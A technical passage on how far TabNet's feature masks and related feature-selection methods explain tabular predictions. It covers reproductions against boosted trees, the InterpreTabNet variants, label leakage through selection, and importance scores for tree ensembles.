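The first feature had the higher weight in the first step, so its score shrinks, and the second feature's score is now slightly higher. The third feature's score grows by half but is still far too low to get any weight. If no step used it, the factor multiplying its score would reach about 5 after four steps.

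Arık and Pfister write that γ = 1 allows each feature in only one step, but their formula permits reuse. A feature's factor falls to zero only if some step gave it the full weight of 1, and a feature with a weight of 0.65 keeps 35% of its score. Even a factor of zero doesn't exclude a feature, because it makes the score zero and the other scores may be negative. If they are −0.6 and −0.8, sparsemax gives the feature a weight of 0.8. The prior discourages reuse only for features with positive scores, since moving a negative score towards zero raises it. Negative scores are probably common because batch normalization centres the scores near zero unless training shifts them.

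A second device, the entropy penalty, makes each mask sparser. A mask's entropy is −Σ M log M over the features. It is 0 when one feature has all the weight, 0.65 for the first mask in the table, and 1.10 when three features share the weight equally. Training adds the average entropy over all rows and steps, multiplied by a strength λ, to the usual loss. Because the penalty treats each mask separately, it doesn't stop every step from concentrating on the same few features.

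Sparser masks are easier to read but can reduce accuracy. On the Forest Cover (CoverType) tree-species dataset, Arık and Pfister's network was 97.0% accurate with a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.0001, 96.5% with no penalty and 93.9% with λ = 0.01. Changing γ from 1.5 to 1 or 3 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

### One mask per row

A network with five steps produces five masks for each row. Arık and Pfister combine them by multiplying each step's mask by the sum of the positive numbers in d[i], adding up the weighted masks, and rescaling the total so its entries sum to 1. They call the result the aggregate feature importance mask.

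Suppose the first step in the example outputs 2 and −1, and the second outputs 0.5 and 0.5. The positive outputs sum to 2 in the first step and 1 in the second, so the first mask counts twice as much as the second. The aggregate mask is then 0.60 for the first feature, 0.40 for the second and 0 for the third. Averaging the aggregate masks over all rows gives a feature-usage score for the whole dataset.

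The step weights ignore the final linear layer. If that layer multiplies the second step's two outputs by +1 and −1, they cancel and the step adds nothing to the prediction, but its mask still makes up a third of the aggregate. The masks are also a poor measure of the size of an effect. As Arık and Pfister acknowledge, mask weights would correspond to importance if each step were linear, but the steps are not linear. A feature with a weight of 0.1 can affect the prediction more than one with 0.9 if the next layer multiplies it by a large enough number. An aggregate weight of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the feature accounts for 60% of the prediction.

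### The original experiments

Arık and Pfister first tested feature selection on six synthetic datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, each with 10,000 training rows. The same few features determine the label in every row of Syn1 to Syn3, while the relevant features vary from row to row in Syn4 to Syn6. In Syn4, for example, the label is determined by either X1 and X2 or X3 to X6, depending on the value of X11.

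The table shows AUCs for TabNet and some competing methods. L2X and INVASE also select features for each row, but they use separate networks for selection and prediction. "Known features" is a network that received only the features that matter for at least some rows.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with all features | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
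| Tree ensemble | 0.574 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.684 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| L2X | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.862 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| INVASE | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| Known features | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| TabNet | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

TabNet did far better than the network with all features and about as well as INVASE, which has more than three times as many parameters. The only tree ensemble in the experiment averages randomized trees, so TabNet wasn't compared with gradient boosting. Selecting features separately for each row should help on the last three datasets, but Syn6 was the only one where TabNet clearly beat the network with known features. On Syn4 and Syn5, the differences were smaller than TabNet's standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.009.

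These AUCs measure prediction, not whether the masks were right. The paper's pictures of masks on Syn2 and Syn4 show almost no weight on irrelevant features and, on Syn4, weight on X11. But Arık and Pfister trained the networks for these pictures on 10 million rows because that made the masks sharper. The pictures therefore show what the masks can look like with a thousand times more data than the networks in the table had.

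"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" reported that TabNet outperformed boosted trees on several real datasets. TabNet's accuracy was 96.99% against XGBoost's 89.34% on Forest Cover, and 99.2% against 71.1% on Poker Hand, where the task is to name a poker hand from the suits and ranks of its five cards. Its squared error was a tenth of a boosted model's on data from a robot arm, and it was about 1% better than CatBoost on store sales. On four customer and census datasets, it matched boosted trees or did slightly worse.

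The TabNet paper attributed its poker result partly to selecting features for each row, and listed an ordinary network's accuracy as only 50%. A later comparison undermines that explanation. In *InterpreTabNet*, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary network with no masks classified 99.7% of the hands correctly, compared with 99.0% for TabNet.

### Re-tests against boosted trees

The Forest Cover result also changes with a stronger baseline. Arık and Pfister took their settings for boosted trees from an earlier paper on running XGBoost on graphics processors. In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) tuned every model on the same split of these data. Ensembles of five XGBoost models reached 96.9% when tuned and 96.4% at default settings, while a single TabNet averaged 95.7%. Comparing ensembles with a single network somewhat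 favours XGBoost, but averaging five models is unlikely to explain its rise from 89% to 96%. Radenovic and colleagues also reported 89% for XGBoost on the same data when comparing it with NAMs, and that figure is probably too low as well.

Across 11 datasets, TabNet had an average rank of 7.5, the worst of the nine deep models in the study. An ordinary network had an average rank of 4.8 and beat TabNet on nine of the 11 datasets. Arık and Pfister had argued that sparse selection helps a network learn by not wasting capacity on irrelevant features. That may be true of tables with many useless columns, like the synthetic ones, but these results show no general benefit.

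Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, tested whether deep models do as well on new datasets as in the papers that introduced them. They tuned XGBoost and four deep models, with up to 1,000 trials per dataset, on three datasets from each of the TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net papers and two that appeared in none of those papers. TabNet reproduced its published results and beat XGBoost on all three datasets from its own paper, but XGBoost won on seven of the other eight. On those eight, TabNet's error was on average 10.5% higher than that of the best model for each dataset. XGBoost's figure was 3.3%, averaged over all 11 datasets because none came from an XGBoost paper.

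Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that authors may choose datasets that suit their model, or tune it more extensively on the datasets in their papers. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon could reproduce the original results, so they rule out a faulty implementation.

Both re-tests may still underrate TabNet slightly. Arık and Pfister recommend starting with a high learning rate and lowering it during training, but neither study lowered it. Gorishniy and colleagues also didn't use pretraining, in which TabNet first learns to fill in hidden values from the other columns. On a physics dataset, pretraining had raised TabNet's accuracy from 57.5% to 61.4% with 1,000 labelled rows, but by only 0.3 points with 100,000.

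TabNet is not among the leading models on recent benchmarks such as TabArena, but it is still used in applied work, where it can come close to boosted trees. In *Prostate-VarBench*, Arellano Tavara, Kumar and colleagues (2025) classified 193,278 genetic variants linked to prostate cancer as benign, harmful or uncertain. TabNet reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 89.1%, against 90.6% for XGBoost, 89.4% for a random forest and 88.2% for an ordinary neural network. The gap between TabNet and XGBoost is small enough that the choice between them depends on whether the masks justify losing 1.5 percentage points.

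### A stability score for masks

Two unrelated research groups have published modified versions of TabNet under the name InterpreTabNet.

The first version comes from *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Wa, Lu and Wang, 2023). It adds layers to the attentive transformer, replaces the ReLU on each step's output with a blend of three smoother functions, and uses entmax instead of sparsemax. Unlike sparsemax, entmax has a setting that controls how readily it sets weights to zero. On Taiwanese credit-card default data, the model had an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.777 for LightGBM and 0.766 for TabNet.

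These differences are small and come from one dataset and a fixed random seed. Wa and colleagues later sorted the columns by importance, split the data again and retrained the models. Their own model got worse, while logistic regression and several others improved. Column order doesn't affect logistic regression, so its improvement probably came from the new split, and differences of about a point may also be noise.

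Their stability score, InterpreStability, is more useful here. It measures how similar the feature importances are across retrained networks. To calculate it, one trains several models, computes each model's importance scores from its masks, and correlates the scores for every pair of models. A correlation above 0.9 counts as 1 point, one between 0.7 and 0.9 as 0.8, and so on down to 0.2 for a correlation between 0 and 0.3. The stability score is the average of these points, unless all the correlations are above 0.9, in which case it is the mean correlation.

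| Training rows | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The modified model is more stable, but its lead nearly disappears with 10,000 rows. The disagreement between retrained TabNets matters more. With 5,000 rows, a third of the pairs had a correlation below 0.3, and no pair exceeded 0.9 at any of the three sizes. An analyst who trained TabNet twice on a few thousand customers could easily get two different lists of the most important features.

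With all 30,000 rows, the modified model scored 0.98, about the same as LightGBM (0.97) and a random forest (0.99). On two datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows, it scored 0.23 and 0.21, which is close to the minimum because even unrelated importance scores usually get 0.2.

As with the reproducible curves of neural basis models, agreement between runs doesn't show that the importance scores are right. Wa and colleagues' formula for importance, unlike Arık and Pfister's, adds up the mask weights without weighting the steps, so a step that adds nothing to the prediction counts as much as one that determines it.

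### Forcing the masks apart

Si and colleagues developed the second InterpreTabNet because they thought TabNet's masks overlapped too much for a user to tell which features matter at which step. On the Adult income data, each of TabNet's four masks spreads its weight over several features, many of which recur from one mask to the next. Si and colleagues attribute this reuse partly to the entropy penalty. Even with only two steps, TabNet's masks together covered every feature.

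Their model treats each mask as a random draw from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which approximates picking one feature at random but is smooth enough to train by gradient descent. Training rewards the model when the distributions at different steps differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows very large when one puts weight where the other puts almost none. The parameter r_M sets the size of the reward.

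A search procedure chooses r_M by training the model repeatedly and checking whether the masks meet criteria for readability, such as having two or three main features, each with 20% to 25% of the weight. It then picks the most accurate model among the values of r_M that meet the criteria often enough. The resulting masks are sparse and hardly overlap within a single row. Because the procedure selects for these properties, they are not evidence that the masks describe the model better.

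The masks also separate features less completely across rows. Si and colleagues list the main features of each mask for a sample of 50 people from the Adult data. Work class is a main feature of three of the four masks, and marital status, relationship and capital gain are each main features of two.

| Dataset | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (2024) | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.6% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
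| Forest Cover | 94.2% | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Poker Hand | 99.0% | 99.5% | 75.6% |
| Mushroom | 99.9% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Customer churn | 76.2% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| Diabetes | 56.9% | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Higgs | 52.9% | 53.1% | 72.7% |

Si and colleagues call the accuracy competitive, but on three of the seven datasets, the network whose masks were forced to differ scored 1.5 to 3.3 points lower than TabNet. On Higgs, both networks did little better than chance at telling two kinds of particle collision apart. A mask for such a model may be easy to read, but it can't show which features identify a Higgs boson. XGBoost had at most 200 trees in this study, which probably explains its low score on Forest Cover.

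A more basic objection is that overlap between masks may be accurate. If a model uses age at every step, the masks should show that, and a penalty that removes the overlap changes the model rather than just making the masks easier to read. The problem is worse when two columns carry the same information. The KL term then favours using one column in the first step and the other in the second, so a reader would see two distinct reasons where the data contain only one.

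In a survey of 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning, 13 chose this model's figure as the best way to determine the important features, and three chose TabNet's. The survey measured their preference but did not test whether they read the figures correctly. Si and colleagues also had GPT-4 write explanations of the masks. The prompts included the dataset's name and the features highlighted at each step, but no values, effects or predictions. GPT-4 could therefore give a plausible reason why soil type might matter to a forest, but it could not check whether the network had learned that relationship.

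### What researchers read from the masks

Arellano Tavara and colleagues present the masks as reasons for individual classifications, which a panel of cancer specialists could review. The feature with the most weight overall, 20%, was a field listing a variant's names in other databases. A field for known database identifiers had 11%. The researchers say these weights match clinical guidelines, in which existing evidence counts. The weights could also mean that the model partly recognizes variants that have already been studied, which would make it less reliable on new ones.

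The second most important feature, with 13%, was the prediction of AlphaMissense, another AI model. Expert classifications supplied the labels for only 40.5% of the variants. The researchers acknowledge that another 43.3% were labeled with AlphaMissense's own prediction, and the remaining 16.2% got their labels from a severity rating that is also among the features. The network could therefore get the label from one of its input features for 59.5% of the variants. The masks help by highlighting those features, but recognizing the problem also requires knowing where the labels came from. The researchers leave review of the masks by clinicians to future work.

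In *One scale to rule them all*, Bordieri, Cartechini and colleagues (2026) trained a TabNet-based model on 320 experiments to predict how many cells survive irradiation with protons or carbon ions. Its features describe how the radiation deposits energy at three scales: DNA-sized volumes, volumes about the size of a cell nucleus, and an average along the particle's path. They averaged the masks and found that the model used all three scales, giving the most weight to the smallest and less to the path average. They conclude that several scales contribute to the biological effect, and say that the model's design does not bias this result.

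TabNet's prior discourages repeated use of the same feature, so the model tends to spread its weight over several features even when one would be enough. The finding that all three scales contribute is therefore partly a result of the prior. The features are also different summaries of the same radiation, so a network could probably replace one with another with little loss of accuracy. The study's confidence bands reflect differences between cell lines. They don't show how far the weights would shift if someone trained the network again, and Wa and colleagues found that this variation is large on small datasets.

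## What a zero in a feature mask does and does not show

Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a mask weight of zero "should have no contribution to the decision" for that row. If they are right, a bank whose network gave race a weight of zero at every step, for every applicant, could say that race had no influence on its decisions. The claim holds only if a weight of zero keeps the feature's value out of the layers that follow the mask and the value cannot reach the output any other way.

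### What a zero keeps out

In TabNet, as Arık and Pfister describe it, each step multiplies the features by a mask before passing them to that step's feature transformer. If a feature's mask entry is zero, the product is zero, so the transformer gets the same input whatever the feature's value.

Some software called TabNet produces masks with no zeros. For example, PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet* replaces sparsemax with softmax, with a comment that softmax performs better. Every value therefore enters every step.

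Weights between zero and one are harder to interpret. A reply in the GitHub thread *Research : Binary Mask vs Sparse Mask?* points out that multiplying an age by 0.5 produces "a totally different age". A product of 25 could come from an age of 50 and a weight of 0.5, or an age of 25 and a weight of 1. A product of zero is also ambiguous. The PyTorch Frame code centres each column before masking it, so a feature with a weight of zero gives the next layer roughly the same input as a feature with an average value.

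However, the feature transformer receives the products for all the features together, and the pattern of zeros among them usually reveals which features the mask selected. If that selection depends on a feature the mask hides, the pattern carries information about that feature.

### The route around the mask

TabNet computes its first mask from the output of an initial block that takes in every feature unmasked. A feature with a weight of zero in every mask can therefore still affect the weights of other features. The PyTorch Frame code and an R implementation, *tab network*, both include this initial block.

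Suppose a label depends only on whether a patient is over 65, and the table has two irrelevant yes-or-no columns, coded as −1 and +1. In a TabNet with one decision step, the initial block could use the patient's age to put all the mask's weight on one irrelevant column for older patients and on the other for younger ones. The feature transformer would then receive a nonzero number in one of two positions, and the position would reveal the age group. The network could therefore classify every patient correctly even though its masks gave age a weight of zero in every row and highlighted only the two irrelevant columns.

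The example is invented and extreme, but features used in one step can affect later steps in the same way in any TabNet. The features used in the first step help determine the second mask, which affects the second step's output. A zero for a feature in the second mask therefore doesn't show that the second step's output is independent of that feature.

If a feature is zero in every mask, changing its value would not change the prediction as long as the masks stayed the same. But changing the value can also change the masks, just as changing a feature with a coefficient of zero in TICL3 can change which neighbours that method retrieves. To test whether recorded race affects a prediction, the bank would have to change it, run the whole network again and see whether the prediction changed. If the prediction stayed the same, that would only rule out direct use of the race column, since other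 columns may act as proxies for race.

### How a selection can carry the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied a problem they call encoding, in which a model conveys its prediction through which features it selects rather than through their values. They examined L2X and INVASE, which train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector reads the whole row and chooses some features. The predictor receives their values, with zeros or another placeholder for the rest, and predicts the label.

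INVASE's selector makes a separate yes-or-no choice for each feature. Training maximises, on average over the rows,

log(probability given to the correct label) − λ · (number of features selected)

where λ sets the price of each feature. L2X has no such price but fixes the maximum number of features in advance. Both objectives are meant to reward the selector for finding the most informative features. They don't require the predictor to use the features' values, though, so it can learn to read the label from the selection.

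Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal in a common case, when the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The optimal solution then selects at most one feature per row. The selector itself predicts the class and encodes it in the choice of feature, for example the third feature for the third class. The argument extends to uncertain labels because each selection can stand for a different set of class probabilities, and 11 features allow 2,048 selections.

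L2X came close to this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It selected one pixel out of 784 per image, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although no single pixel contains enough information for that.

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent evaluator network, EVAL-X, to predict the label from random subsets of features. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the row, so the selection carries no information about the label and EVAL-X has to learn from the values. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits. With INVASE's selections, accuracy was 93.1% using INVASE's own predictor but 50.3% using EVAL-X.

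The 11.4% is only an approximate measure of what one pixel reveals. EVAL-X was trained on random selections, which nearly always keep between 350 and 430 of the 784 pixels, so it had practically no training on single pixels and could underrate very sparse selections. This can't explain L2X's 96.0%, which must come mostly from the choice of pixel.

### Features that decide which others matter

Encoding can also hide a control-flow feature, which determines which other features matter for a row. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can choose only the imaging result or only the X-ray based on the troponin value. The selection then gives the predictor enough information to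 distinguish the two cases, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

A second proof covers this case, assuming that the label comes from a tree whose branches lead to different sets of features. The best solution to the joint objective then leaves out any feature used only to choose the branch, because selecting it would add a penalty without improving the prediction.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on the dataset that Arık and Pfister call Syn4. X11 is the control-flow feature in this dataset, so a correct explanation has to include it in every row.

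| Method | Rows where X11 is selected | Relevant features found | Share of selected features that are irrelevant | AUC with own predictor | AUC with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 0.782 | 0.774 |

Their proposed remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections, as in EVAL-X, and trains the selector to find a small set of features from which that predictor does well. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so the selector can't encode the prediction in its choice of features. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, a version with REAL-X's optimisation method but a jointly trained predictor selected X11 in only 35.0% of rows.

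REAL-X has a false-discovery rate of 10.7%, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, so more of the features it selects are irrelevant. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor handle random selections of features. INVASE's short lists contain almost no irrelevant features, but they usually omit the feature that determines which of the others matter.

In theory, L2X and INVASE should never select X11. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was high enough to include X11. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a simpler trick. The selector omits X11 whenever it is negative, which is in half the rows, and the predictor treats a zero in that position as "negative". The real X11 is almost never exactly zero, so the selector can use one fewer feature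 in those rows without reducing accuracy. This works even if both branches use the same features, a case the earlier proof doesn't cover.

More generally, Ellinson and colleagues prove that a model can leave such a feature out of its mask at least as often as the feature falls on its more common side, though training need not produce a model that does this. In their runs on Syn4 to Syn6, INVASE identified X11 in about 51% of rows and L2X did so in about 58%, both close to the 50% expected if the models omitted it this way. If X11 had been added wherever INVASE missed it, INVASE's share of relevant features found would have risen from 83–90% to over 99%.

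### Does TabNet do this?

The proofs do not fully apply to TabNet, because they rely on a penalty for each selected feature. TabNet's entropy penalty only discourages spreading weight over several features, so it does not discourage the network from using X11 in particular. Arık and Pfister's figure of the masks on Syn4 shows weight on X11, though they trained that network on 10 million rows.

TabNet's masks also differ in being soft, which makes it easier to encode a prediction in them. A yes-or-no mask that selects two features conveys only which two they are. A soft mask can also divide the total weight between them in any proportion, say 0.63 and 0.37, and that proportion can encode a finely graded prediction.

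Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, tested TabNet directly. They define leakage as any information a selection conveys beyond the values it shows. A selector has label leakage if knowing which features it selected, in addition to their values, changes the probabilities of the labels, and feature leakage if it changes the probabilities of the hidden values. They prove that a selector is free of both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features.

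Their illustration has two independent binary features and a label equal to their sum:

| x1 | x2 | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can get every label right without ever receiving both features, but only because the selector uses both to determine what the predictor receives.

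For the test, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten binary features and the label

y = (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10)²

Perfect prediction without leakage requires at least five features in every row, because a pair with neither value shown could add either 0 or 1 to the sum. TabNet predicted perfectly with two features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X also exceeded the limit for prediction without leakage, which the researchers calculated by linear programming.

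This shows that TabNet can leak, but the conditions favoured leaking. The networks were trained and tested on the same 1,024 rows, which were all the possible rows, so a code that merely memorised them would have worked perfectly. In a second experiment, with 10,000 training rows of Syn4 and a separate test set, TabNet selected X11 in 99.7% of rows. This is better evidence for Arık and Pfister's claim than their own picture, since it comes from a thousandth of the data. TabNet also found 91.5% of the relevant features, although 29.5% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

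TabNet therefore doesn't leave X11 out of its masks as L2X and INVASE do, at least on these data. But a weight on X11 doesn't show that X11 affected the prediction through the mask. On Syn6, Oosterhuis and colleagues noticed that TabNet usually selected X11 in a later step. If the earlier masks already gave more weight to the right group of features for each row, they must have depended on X11, or on something computed from it, before any mask selected it.

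### Selecting without leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which starts with no features, so its first choice cannot depend on the row. At each later step, the selector uses the values revealed so far to either stop or reveal another feature, and it never removes one. Hidden values cannot influence the selection because the selector never receives them. On Syn4, SUWR selected X11 in every row and reached an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.789 for TabNet, but 20.0% of the features SUWR selected were irrelevant. Its drawbacks are the blind first choice and the extra computation needed to run the selector again at every step.

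The same idea would make TabNet's claim true. If the first mask were the same for every row, later masks could depend only on features that earlier masks had let through. A feature with zero weight in every mask would then have no effect on the prediction. But TabNet would lose the ability to adapt its first step to each row, which is part of what distinguishes it from a decision tree.

REAL-X shows why training the predictor separately isn't enough. In the example of the two-feature sum, a predictor trained on random selections would guess the average label, 1, when it received neither feature. A selector could hide both features whenever they differ, since their sum is then 1, and show both whenever they match. Every prediction would be right, even though the selector hid half the values and the predictor had not learned a code for reading the label from the mask.

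Post-hoc explanations can mislead in a related way, so replacing TabNet with an explained black box doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that methods which explain one class at a time, including SHAP and LIME, can make that class look more likely than it is. They imagine a patient with a 55% chance of readmission whose notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

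Another approach is to change what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are versions of a single statistical model. They identify a weakness common to all three, which is that hidden features are replaced with zeros, as in TabNet. They got more reasonable selections by using several random draws instead.

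Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, also uses random values. For a feature with mask weight m, the predictor receives

m · (real value) + (1 − m) · (value drawn at random from the same column)

A hidden feature then looks like an ordinary value, so a zero can't act as a signal. Training gradually increases the penalty on mask weight, so the model can learn to predict before it has to reduce that weight. On Syn4 to Syn6, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and at most 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It identified X11 in a median of 100% of rows. A typical run took five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

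Hide&Seek did worse on more realistic data. Ellinson and colleagues took feature values from data on real credit-card customers, in which many features are highly correlated, and generated labels with the same formulas. In the three versions where age was used as X11, between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

Their guarantee against leakage also covers only an idealised version, with yes-or-no masks and replacement values that fit the features left in place. The actual method draws each replacement separately, so a hidden age might be replaced with 12 in a row that includes a 30-year mortgage, and a predictor could in principle learn to detect such combinations. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this for X11, even at correlations of 0.9. By the stricter definition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, however, Hide&Seek can still leak, because it uses the whole row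 to compute the mask.

### What the aggregate mask leaves out

Even without leakage, the single mask that TabNet reports for a row can misstate which features mattered. This aggregate mask weights each step by its positive outputs and ignores the final linear layer, which can reverse the ranking of the features. Suppose that two steps each activate one unit:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the unit | 4 | 1 |
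| Weight in the final layer | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Actual share of the output | 17% | 83% |
| Share in the aggregate mask | 80% | 20% |

If step 1 used only age and step 2 only income, the aggregate mask would give age a weight of 0.80 and income 0.20, although income supplied five-sixths of the output.

The aggregate mask also has no sign. If the final weight for step 2 were −2, the output would change from 2.4 to −1.6, and a classifier might reject an applicant it would otherwise have accepted, but the mask would stay the same. A mask weight of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a value that raises the score or one that lowers it, whereas a NAM's curve shows which it does.

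Because the output is a sum over steps, software could partly fix these two defects by replacing the step weights with each step's actual contribution, including its sign. With several classes, it would need a separate set of contributions for each. This would still not divide a step's contribution among the features that the step combines.

A zero in the aggregate mask can also hide a feature's influence on later steps. Arık and Pfister reason that if a step's outputs are all negative, its features contribute nothing to the decision, but such a step still passes information to the next mask. For example, a step could put all its weight on X11, add nothing to the prediction itself, and use X11 to choose the features for the next step. The step's own mask would give X11 a weight of 1, while the aggregate mask would give it a weight of 0 unless another step also used it. The separate masks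 are therefore the better place to look for control-flow features.

### The dispute over attention

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention, the weights with which a network combines its representations of the words in a text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. It also found that very different weights, substituted into the trained network, could give nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that this makes it hard to claim that the original weights explain the prediction.

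Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so the alternatives didn't come from a trained model. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They trained whole networks to predict similarly with different attention, then checked whether the resulting weights helped a simpler network. The original weights helped more than the alternatives, which suggests that they had captured something about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that on some datasets attention was hardly needed.

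One problem with interpreting attention weights doesn't apply to TabNet. The networks in this dispute typically mixed information from neighbouring words before applying attention, so a weight on "good" could be a weight on "not good". TabNet multiplies the original columns by its masks, so a weight on age in the first mask applies to age alone.

The objection about alternatives does apply to feature masks. If two columns hold the same information, a network can put its weight on either, and Wa and colleagues found that retrained TabNets often differed in which features they marked as important. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, since another network's masks don't show that this network's masks misdescribe it. But differences between the masks do count against reading either set as a fact about the data.

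An ordinary network without feature masks did slightly better than TabNet on Poker Hand, which raises the question of whether TabNet needs its attention masks at all.

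## How tree ensembles are explained

Gradient-boosted trees, such as those built with XGBoost or LightGBM, and random forests are explained after training, because they have no feature masks and their usual training does not make them readable. Users can compute importance scores, which give one number per feature for the whole dataset, or SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features.

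### Four importance scores

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) lists split count, gain and permutation importance as the usual global measures of feature importance for trees. Leave-one-feature-out is another option, but it requires training a new model for every feature.

| Score | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
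| Split count | Count the splits that test the feature | How often do the trees test it? |
| Gain | Add up the fall in training error from those splits | How much did splits on it improve the fit? |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle the feature among the test rows and measure the rise in error | How much worse does this model do when the feature's values are wrong? |
| Leave-one-feature-out | Retrain without the feature and compare test errors | How much worse does a new model do without the column? |

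Split count and gain take almost no extra computation, because the software can record them while it grows the trees. Both tend to be too high for features with many distinct values. A yes-or-no column can divide the rows in only one way, while training can choose the best of 999 thresholds for a column with 1,000 distinct values. Even if neither column is related to the label, the best of 999 chance divisions will usually fit the training labels better than a single one. In an extreme case, a deep tree could use patients' record numbers to memorise every training label, which would give the record number a very high gain even though its permutation importance on new patients would be about zero.

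Permutation importance has a different problem. Shuffling correlated features creates impossible rows. If a table has columns for age and years in work, shuffling age produces 20-year-olds who have worked for 35 years. The training data contain no such people, so the score depends partly on whatever the model outputs for them.

With the duplicated temperature column, the models x1, 3x1 − 2x2 and 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 make identical predictions as long as x1 and x2 are equal. Shuffling x1 breaks that equality and, if temperature has a variance of 1, raises the models' mean squared errors by 2, 18 and 0.5 respectively.

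Leave-one-feature-out creates no impossible rows, but it gives both temperature columns a score of zero, because a new model can use whichever one is left. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* points out that this method compares two different models, while permutation importance examines one. Leave-one-feature-out can help a hospital decide whether a test is worth recording, but it doesn't show how the existing model uses the test. It is also slow, since 100 features require 100 rounds of training. In the same article's small timing experiment, it took about ten times as long as permutation importance for a random forest. For the foundation model TabICL, which needs no training on a new table, the two methods took about the same time.

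### Gain on two small trees

Gain can also fall when a feature's effect grows. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Each tree has four leaves with equal numbers of patients, and every patient's label equals the tree's prediction.

| | Neither symptom | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

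Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to that output for every patient with a cough, so cough has a larger effect than in Model A. Model A splits on fever first and then cough, but Model B splits on cough first because it is now the better first split.

With squared error, the gain of a split is the amount by which it reduces the variance of the labels within groups. In Model A, the variance starts at 1,200. The split on fever lowers it to 800 and the splits on cough lower it to zero, so the gain is 400 for fever and 800 for cough. In Model B, the variance starts at 1,425. Cough lowers it to 800 and fever lowers it to zero, so the gain is 625 for cough and 800 for fever.

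| Score | Cough in A | Fever in A | Cough in B | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain | 800 | 400 | 625 | 800 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 |
| SHAP value for a patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

Gain gives the feature tested last all the credit for the joint effect of the two symptoms. Different trees in a large ensemble test features in different orders, so some of this distortion may average out, but this is not guaranteed. Permutation importance and SHAP both give cough more credit in Model B.

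### The Shapley value of an AND

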